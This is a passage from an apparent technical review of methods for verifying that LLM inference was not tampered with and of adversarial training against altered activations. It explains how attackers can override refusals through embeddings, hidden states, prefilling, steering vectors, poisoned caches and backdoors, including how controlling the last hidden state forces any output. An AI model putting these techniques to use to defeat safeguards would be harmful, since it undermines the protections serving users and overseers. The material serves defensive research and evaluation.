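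The table shows how many bytes per token each fingerprint needed to detect an 8-bit cache almost perfectly. For this comparison, Karvonen and colleagues trained a new detector on TOPLOC's values, so TOPLOC did better than it would have with its original fixed limits.

| Model and hardware | DiFR's activation check | TOPLOC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, both sides on H200 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, both sides on H200 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
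| Qwen3-30B-A3B, provider on A100 and checker on H200 | 7.25 | 32 |

Using different hardware multiplied the resources needed for the check by about 25 for DiFR and nearly 60 for TOPLOC, so operators have a practical reason to standardise their software and GPUs.

An operator can also use these methods to check its own servers. Rinberg and colleagues propose a separate, isolated server that reruns answers before or after they leave the data centre. They designed it to catch an intruder smuggling out the model's weights in its answers, but it could also detect altered activations. Prefill processes tokens 3 to 10 times as fast as decode, so rechecking every answer might add 10–33% to the computation required.

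Checking a random sample takes less computation than checking every answer, and it works well against faults that affect every answer but poorly against targeted tampering. If the operator checks 1% of answers and an attacker alters ten, the chance that at least one altered answer is checked is about 10% (1 − 0.99¹⁰), rising to 63% if the attacker alters 100. Even then, the check has to detect the change from that one answer, without being able to average over thousands of tokens.

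### TensorCommitments: checking selected layers

*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for checking a model's internals without having to rerun the model. It uses a cryptographic commitment, a short value that fixes a set of numbers without revealing them. After sending the commitment, the provider can't change the numbers without being detected.

1. The provider runs the model and keeps the hidden states that each layer produces.
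2. It arranges these numbers in a grid, fits a polynomial to them and computes a commitment from the polynomial. A tree structure combines the commitments into one value, which the provider sends with the answer.
3. The checker then chooses which layers to examine.
4. The provider reveals the requested numbers, with short proofs that they match the commitment.
5. The checker recomputes those numbers from their inputs and the model's weights, and accepts small rounding differences.

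Fitting a polynomial in one variable to 4,096 numbers took 4.1 seconds. Arranging the numbers in a two-dimensional grid cut this to 0.125 seconds.

The checker can't check every layer, so it favours those where a change is likely to affect the output most. It can also pick some layers at random, so that an attacker can't rely on any particular layer going unchecked.

For Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, the method added 98.6 milliseconds (0.97%) to an answer that took 10.2 seconds. Checking took 12 milliseconds without a GPU. The method detected 96.0% of the attacks in the main comparison, while TOPLOC detected 82.6%. When the provider secretly used 4-bit weights, their detection rates were 90% and 62%. On three newer models from the Qwen and Gemma families, the method detected 95–96% of attacks.

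The comparison with TOPLOC needs some caution because Baser and colleagues designed several of the attacks to exploit TOPLOC's known weaknesses. They also reported that comparing the complete last-layer activations detected 0% of attacks, which is hard to reconcile with 82.6% for TOPLOC, since TOPLOC uses a compressed version of the same activations. Ong and colleagues had reported that comparing the complete activations missed nothing.

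Baser and colleagues say that the method doesn't prove the whole computation correct. It can miss a change in a layer that nobody examines or one within the rounding tolerance. It also depends on a one-time setup that uses secret numbers, and anyone who kept them could forge commitments.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A cryptographic proof can cover every layer, and the checker doesn't have to repeat the work. A simple test for matrix multiplication shows how this is possible. Suppose a provider says that A · B = C, where each matrix has 4,096 rows and columns. Computing the product takes about 69 billion multiplications. Instead, the checker can choose a random vector r and test whether

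A · (B · r) = C · r

This takes about 50 million multiplications, and a wrong C will almost certainly fail the test. Proof systems for language models extend this idea to the other steps of the computation. They also let the provider commit to the weights beforehand, so the checker doesn't need a copy. Zero-knowledge proofs keep the weights secret because they reveal nothing beyond the truth of the statement being proved.

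Proofs used to be far too slow. Assuming a separate proof for every token, Ong and colleagues estimated that zkLLM, an earlier system, would need about 23 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model. Newer systems prove many tokens together.

In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved a 4,096-token run of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. Across the models tested, proofs took 41 to 50 times as long as the computation. A proof for a 4,096-token request costs about 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. It is 134.8 MiB, and one processor core can check it in 19 seconds. It covers every layer, the random choice of tokens, and the point where the answer stops. Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights, so it suits open models.

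FlashProve, Anthropic's prototype for provable inference, keeps the model's weights secret. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) suggests using it to show that a routing service hasn't substituted another model and that an attacker hasn't tampered with the tokens. According to Solberg, FlashProve handles Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with about 400 billion parameters, and its proofs are about 18.8 MB. By default, a proof covers only the one token that follows a passage of text. An optional setting covers every token of a reply but checks them less strictly. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives FlashProve's overhead as 70 to 95 times.

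Both systems avoid the rounding problem by replacing the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. The same input then always gives the same result, so the checker can require an exact match. But this version behaves slightly differently from the original model. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picked the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Its versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of knowledge and school mathematics, so the changes seem to affect wording more than ability.

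A provider would have to serve the whole-number version to customers, because the proof doesn't cover the original. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to remove this requirement by proving that unmodified serving stayed within measured rounding limits. Those limits bring back a tolerance, and the method is still slow. A proof for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, took 450 seconds of GPU time.

Providers could save money by proving only some answers. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), an auditor sends requests like any other customer and asks for proofs afterwards, so the provider doesn't know in advance which answers it will have to prove. At Sable's speed, proving one answer in 100 would still add 41–50% to the computing, and one in 1,000 would add 4–5%. Like other spot checks, random audits could miss targeted tampering. A customer who doubted an answer could ask for a proof of it, if the provider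 had kept the prompt, the answer and the seed.

*Seal, Then Sample* saves work by proving only randomly chosen parts of a single computation. In one run, the provider committed to 163 parts and proved five of them in 21 minutes. Computing the whole-number model took 13.5 hours, so proving wasn't the main obstacle in that run.

### What each method certifies

| Method | What a successful check shows | What it leaves open | Extra work |
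|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication tag | The message arrived as the sender sent it | Whether the sender was honest | About one processor core per 13.9 GB each second |
| Attestation | The machine started with the expected software | Later intrusions, flaws in the software, physical attacks | 1–3% if well configured |
| Exact recomputation | The output is exactly what the model gives for that prompt and seed | Answers nobody checks | A repeat run, with records from the provider |
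| TOPLOC | The text and last hidden states fit the prompt and model, within a tolerance | Whether the model chose the text | A prefill pass by the checker |
| DiFR, tokens | The tokens fit the prompt, model, settings and seed, judged over a batch | Small or rare changes | A prefill pass by the checker |
| DiFR, activations | The text and recorded hidden states fit the prompt and model, within a tolerance | Whether the model chose the text | A prefill pass by the checker |
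| TensorCommitments | The selected parts of the computation are right, within a tolerance | Layers not selected | About 1% for the provider |
| Sable | Every layer, token choice and stopping point is exactly right for the whole-number model | How closely that model matches the original | 41–50 times the computation |
| FlashProve | By default, one token is exactly right for the whole-number model | Random sampling and, by default, the other tokens | 70–95 times the computation |

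Methods that recompute the answer from the prompt can detect a tampered key–value cache, because the checker computes its own keys and values. If the altered cache changed the original answer, it won't match the checker's. This works even if another customer's request poisoned the cache, which an authentication tag would miss because the tag would still be valid. The checker needs the complete prompt, including any system prompt that the operator keeps from users.

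None of these methods evaluates the model itself. If a downloaded model has a hidden branch in its graph and the checker uses the same graph, both copies will compute the same altered activations and the check will pass. The reference copy therefore has to come from a trusted source.

The choice of method also depends on whether the checker has the model's weights. TOPLOC, DiFR, TensorCommitments and exact recomputation all require the weights, so customers can use these methods only for open models. The owner of a closed model can use them to monitor its own servers, but its customers need the provider to offer attestation or a zero-knowledge proof.

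## Should models be trained to withstand altered activations?

Training can make a model refuse more reliably when someone changes its activations slightly, or changes only its input embeddings. It can't protect a model from an attacker who can write any values into the last layer. Most attackers who could alter a deployed model's activations could change them by any amount, so this training is a weak defence against tampering. Its main benefit so far is better resistance to harmful prompts.

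### Latent adversarial training

Adversarial training means attacking a model during training and teaching it to behave well under the attack. Latent adversarial training (LAT) attacks the activations instead of the prompt. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, split the model into a function f, which turns a prompt x into hidden states, and a function g, which turns hidden states into an answer. Each training step then has two parts:

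1. **Attack.** With the weights fixed, find the perturbation δ, no longer than a limit ε, that minimises loss(g(f(x) + δ), harmful answer).
2. **Defence.** With δ fixed, update the weights to minimise loss(g(f(x) + δ), refusal).

The loss is low when the model assigns an answer a high probability. The attack therefore makes the harmful answer as likely as it can within the limit, and the defence makes the refusal likely despite the attack. The search for δ follows the gradient in small steps and shrinks δ back whenever it exceeds the limit. Training also includes ordinary conversations so that the model keeps its general abilities.

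They perturbed the prompt's hidden states at four layers and chose the limits on perturbation size by trial and error. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes a version with a limit of 6.0 and 16 search steps. The limit is hard to interpret without knowing the typical length of a hidden state, which varies between models and layers.

On Llama 3 8B, the full method combined refusal training with perturbed embeddings and hidden states. It cut the success rate of prefilling attacks, which start the model's answer for it, from 49% to 7%. Ordinary refusal training alone cut it to 14%, so the perturbations account for only part of the reduction. The full method also lowered the MMLU score from 63.8% to 61.3%, while refusal training alone left it unchanged.

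All six attacks in these tests used text. The results show that perturbing activations in training helps against harmful prompts, but they don't measure how well the trained model withstands altered activations.

### Training on random noise

Gu and colleagues did test their models with altered activations. Their method, layer-wise adversarial patch training, skips the search. They add the random noise from their attack at layers where it had previously broken the model's refusals, then train the model for 20 steps to give its original safe answer despite the noise.

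The researchers blended the trained weights with the original ones to limit the damage to other abilities. They gave the trained weights as large a share as they could, up to half, while keeping accuracy on a common-sense test within five percentage points of the original model's.

The gains varied widely across six models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At the most vulnerable layer, the attack's success rate fell from 60% to 28% on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, but only from 35% to 30% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The blend for the 8B model contained only 10% of the trained weights, which probably explains much of the difference.

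The test used the same kind of noise as the training. The researchers didn't retest the trained models against their own stronger, gradient-based attack.

### Stronger defences and stronger attacks

*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (Easley and Farquhar, 2026) reports the best results against an attacker who controls embeddings. Its method, AdLIRA, trains the middle third of the model to represent a harmful instruction like one that the model would refuse. It then trains the first third to find new representations that get past this defence, and repeats the cycle. The search has no fixed size limit, since the first third can learn any representation that gradient descent finds.

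In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) combined perturbed embeddings with a wider range of natural-sounding harmful prompts generated by another language model. They did not limit the size of the perturbations, only the number of search steps. They used text attacks in their tests.

| Study | Model | Attack | Success before | Success after | Effect on ordinary use |
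|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | Random noise at the worst layer | 36% | 13% | School mathematics: 91% to 87% |
| Easley and Farquhar | Gemma 2 9B | Full control of the embeddings | 95% | 49% | MMLU: down 0.2% |
| Easley and Farquhar | Llama 3.1 8B | Full control of the embeddings | 94% | 28% | MMLU: up 2.2% |
| Hu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Any of five text attacks | 100% | 36% | Harmless requests answered: 66% to 46% |
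| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | Any of five text attacks | 100% | 18% | Harmless requests answered: 75% to 46% |

The AdLIRA results are impressive because the attacker could change every number in the embeddings. With AdLIRA, the Gemma model resisted that attacker better than models with older defences resisted an attacker who controlled only a thirty-second of the numbers. But a failed search doesn't rule out a harmful perturbation that a longer or cleverer search might find.

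Circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts a model's internal representations of harmful content, stopped nearly every attack in its developers' tests. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) then attacked two of the protected models through their embeddings, with no limit on the size of the change. They allowed 2,000 search steps instead of the 200 they used on ordinary models, and checked the output at 20 points along the way. The attack eventually succeeded on every request they tested.

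Hu and colleagues also retested LAT and found that at least one of their five text attacks worked on 94% of requests to the LAT version of Llama 3 8B. That version answered only 44% of harmless requests in a test for excessive refusals, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues had measured 99.8% on their own set of harmless requests. The safety gains and the side effects both depend heavily on the choice of test.

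### Why training can't protect the last hidden state

A model computes its output scores by multiplying the last token's final hidden state h, after a rescaling step, by a fixed matrix W:

scores = W · h

Each row of W belongs to one token, and that token's score is the row multiplied by h. No later step can detect that h is wrong. An attacker who can write h freely therefore decides which token scores highest, however the model was trained.

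The attacker doesn't even need to solve an equation. If the model ever writes "Sure" in a harmless conversation, some hidden state gives "Sure" the highest score. The attacker can record that state on a copy of the model and write it into the victim's system. By doing the same for each token in turn, they can produce any text made of tokens that the model normally uses. Harmful instructions consist of the same tokens as harmless ones, so training can't put them out of reach without preventing the model from writing ordinary text. (A few tokens may have no hidden state that ranks them first, but the model never ranks them first in normal use either.)

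Training can help when the attacker can make only small changes. Suppose each hidden state has two numbers and is rescaled to length 5. "Sorry" has the row (2, 0) and "Sure" has the row (0, 2).

| | Honest state | Score for "Sorry" | Score for "Sure" | Smallest change that produces a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | (4, 3) | 8 | 6 | 0.71 |
| After training | (5, 0) | 10 | 0 | 3.54 |

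An attacker limited to changes of length 1 can make the untrained model answer "Sure" but not the trained one. An attacker who can replace the whole state can set it to (0, 5) and get "Sure" from both. In general, the smallest change that makes the scores of tokens a and b equal has a length equal to the gap between those scores divided by the length of the difference between the two tokens' rows. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) describes a similar safety margin, the largest change to the last hidden state that a prediction can tolerate.

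It may also help if the attacker can alter activations only in certain places, because later layers can learn to correct the change. But the defence has to cover the right places. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested language models used as classifiers and found that protecting only the last token failed, because attention brought in altered information from earlier tokens. Protecting only the late layers was also generally ineffective.

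An attacker who can replace every hidden state at one layer, even an early one, can copy in the states from a different prompt. The model would then respond to that prompt, so it would be no safer than it is against arbitrary text.

### Which attackers face a limit?

The table applies this condition to each position from which someone might alter activations.

| Attacker | Limit on the change | Could training help? |
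|---|---|---|
| User who uploads embeddings | Only at the input | Partly |
| User whose device runs the last layers | None, and the device picks the tokens | No |
| Network attacker, or a machine early in a pipeline | One layer, but any size | Perhaps, but untested |
| Machine that runs the last layers | None | No |
| Inference provider, or a plugin that runs code | None | No |
| Supplier of a steering vector or poisoned examples | One direction, often at a strength the victim sets | Yes |
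| Publisher of a model with a hidden branch | None, since the publisher can adjust it after training | No |
| Someone who replaces a stored cache | None | No |
| Customer who poisons a shared passage | Only values that some text can produce | Partly |
| Someone who causes bit flips | Few numbers, but possibly enormous changes | A little |
| Participant in shared training | None on their own layers | No |

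Steering vectors fit the condition best. The victim installs the vector and usually chooses its strength, so a model that keeps refusing harmful requests under moderate steering would give real protection. The training would have to let harmless steering keep working, because the victim installed the vector for that purpose.

To protect against bit flips, the server could check that each number is within a set range, which would take less compute than training the model to withstand them. A high upper limit would catch the very large values that the most damaging flips produce, without affecting normal activations. Smaller errors mostly cause occasional wrong answers, which refusal training doesn't address.

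An attacker who swaps in a cache computed from different text has in effect changed the prompt, so the model has no abnormal activations to resist.

### Reasons to do it anyway

One argument for robustness is defence in depth. Operators misconfigure networks and researchers keep finding flaws in serving software, so a model that tolerates some tampering might limit the damage when other protections fail. This argument is strongest for services that accept embeddings from users, because authentication tags and text filters on the prompt don't help there.

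The better-supported argument is that activation attacks reveal weaknesses that text attacks can also exploit. Schwinn and colleagues attacked models through their embeddings, then used them to write ordinary text prompts that got past the safeguards of unaltered models.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the link more broadly in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used text attacks, altered activations and altered weights to try to recover hazardous biology knowledge from 65 versions of Llama 3 8B trained to forget it. Versions that were more vulnerable to altered activations also tended to be more vulnerable to text attacks that the developers hadn't trained against. Adding tampering results to a forecast based on text attacks raised its correlation with the worst text attack from 0.77 to 0.83.

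The link was weaker for a private text attack from the UK AI Security Institute. In a smaller experiment on refusals, with nine models, the researchers found no clear evidence of a reliable correlation. They compare these tests to designing a building for several times its expected load. That is a good reason to test models with altered activations, even where no attacker could alter them once deployed, but it doesn't show that training against the same alterations fixes the weaknesses.

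Sheshadri and colleagues also used LAT to suppress trained-in backdoors in five models without knowing the triggers. LAT also made deliberately removed knowledge harder to restore, with brief retraining closing 60% of the gap to the original model when LAT was used and 75% when it wasn't. Che and colleagues found no such benefit. After the most effective tampering attack, a model trained with a forgetting method called RMU scored 57% on hazardous biology and one trained with both RMU and LAT scored 64%, compared with 70% for the original model.

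### What the training costs and misses

LAT takes a modest amount of computation for small models. Sheshadri and colleagues' method took about nine times as many passes through the model as ordinary refusal training, but every run finished in under 12 hours. He and colleagues report that an eight-step search for perturbations accounts for about two-thirds of LAT's computation. They cut the total by 30% on average, partly by searching on a smaller copy of the model, with a moderate loss of robustness. None of these experiments used a model with more than 14 billion parameters, so it is unknown how much computation LAT would take for the largest models or how much it would help them.

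Lost usefulness is a bigger concern. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) warns that LAT can severely reduce usefulness and needs more than 150,000 training examples, although the paper is promoting a rival method. Hu and colleagues' Llama model went from answering 66% of harmless requests to 46%, which would be a large loss to accept for protection against an attacker who may never get access.

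The protection also may not extend beyond the perturbations used in training. *Latent Fusion Jailbreak* (2025) describes a version of LAT that was trained and tested against only one attack. That test doesn't measure how well the defense works when an attacker changes the layer, direction or strength. Training on refusals with more varied opening phrases might help without any perturbations. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that this can weaken attacks that remove a model's refusal direction.

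Most of this training also teaches the model only to refuse harmful requests. It wouldn't stop a steering vector from making a model promote a soft drink, or an altered cache from making a medical chatbot give false reassurance, because the user's question is harmless in both cases. Teaching a model to answer every question correctly under any perturbation would be much harder.

An authentication tag detects tampering of any size on a network or in a cache store, and it has no effect on the model's answers. An attacker who controls the serving software can change the prompt or the answer instead, so even a perfectly robust model wouldn't protect the user.

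### Do standards or laws require it?

None of the main standards and laws specifically requires models to withstand altered activations. The EU AI Act of 2024 comes closest. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be suitably robust against errors and faults, and to resist attempts by unauthorised people to change their outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must address attacks such as poisoned training data, poisoned models and deceptive inputs. The general duty to resist such attempts would cover altered activations, but a provider could presumably meet it with access controls, authentication and backup systems. Article 55 requires adversarial testing and adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, but it does not require the tests to include attacks on activations.

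The other three are guidance, not law:

- The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, lists security and resilience among the qualities of trustworthy AI. Following it is voluntary.
- MITRE ATLAS catalogues the techniques that attackers use against AI systems, including manipulation of the model itself. It helps defenders plan but sets no level of robustness.
- OWASP, a software-security organisation, includes supply-chain attacks and model poisoning in its 2025 list of the top ten risks for language model applications. The list also has an entry on "vector and embedding weaknesses", which mainly concerns the databases that retrieval systems search.

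A company could therefore follow all four without ever testing its model with altered activations.
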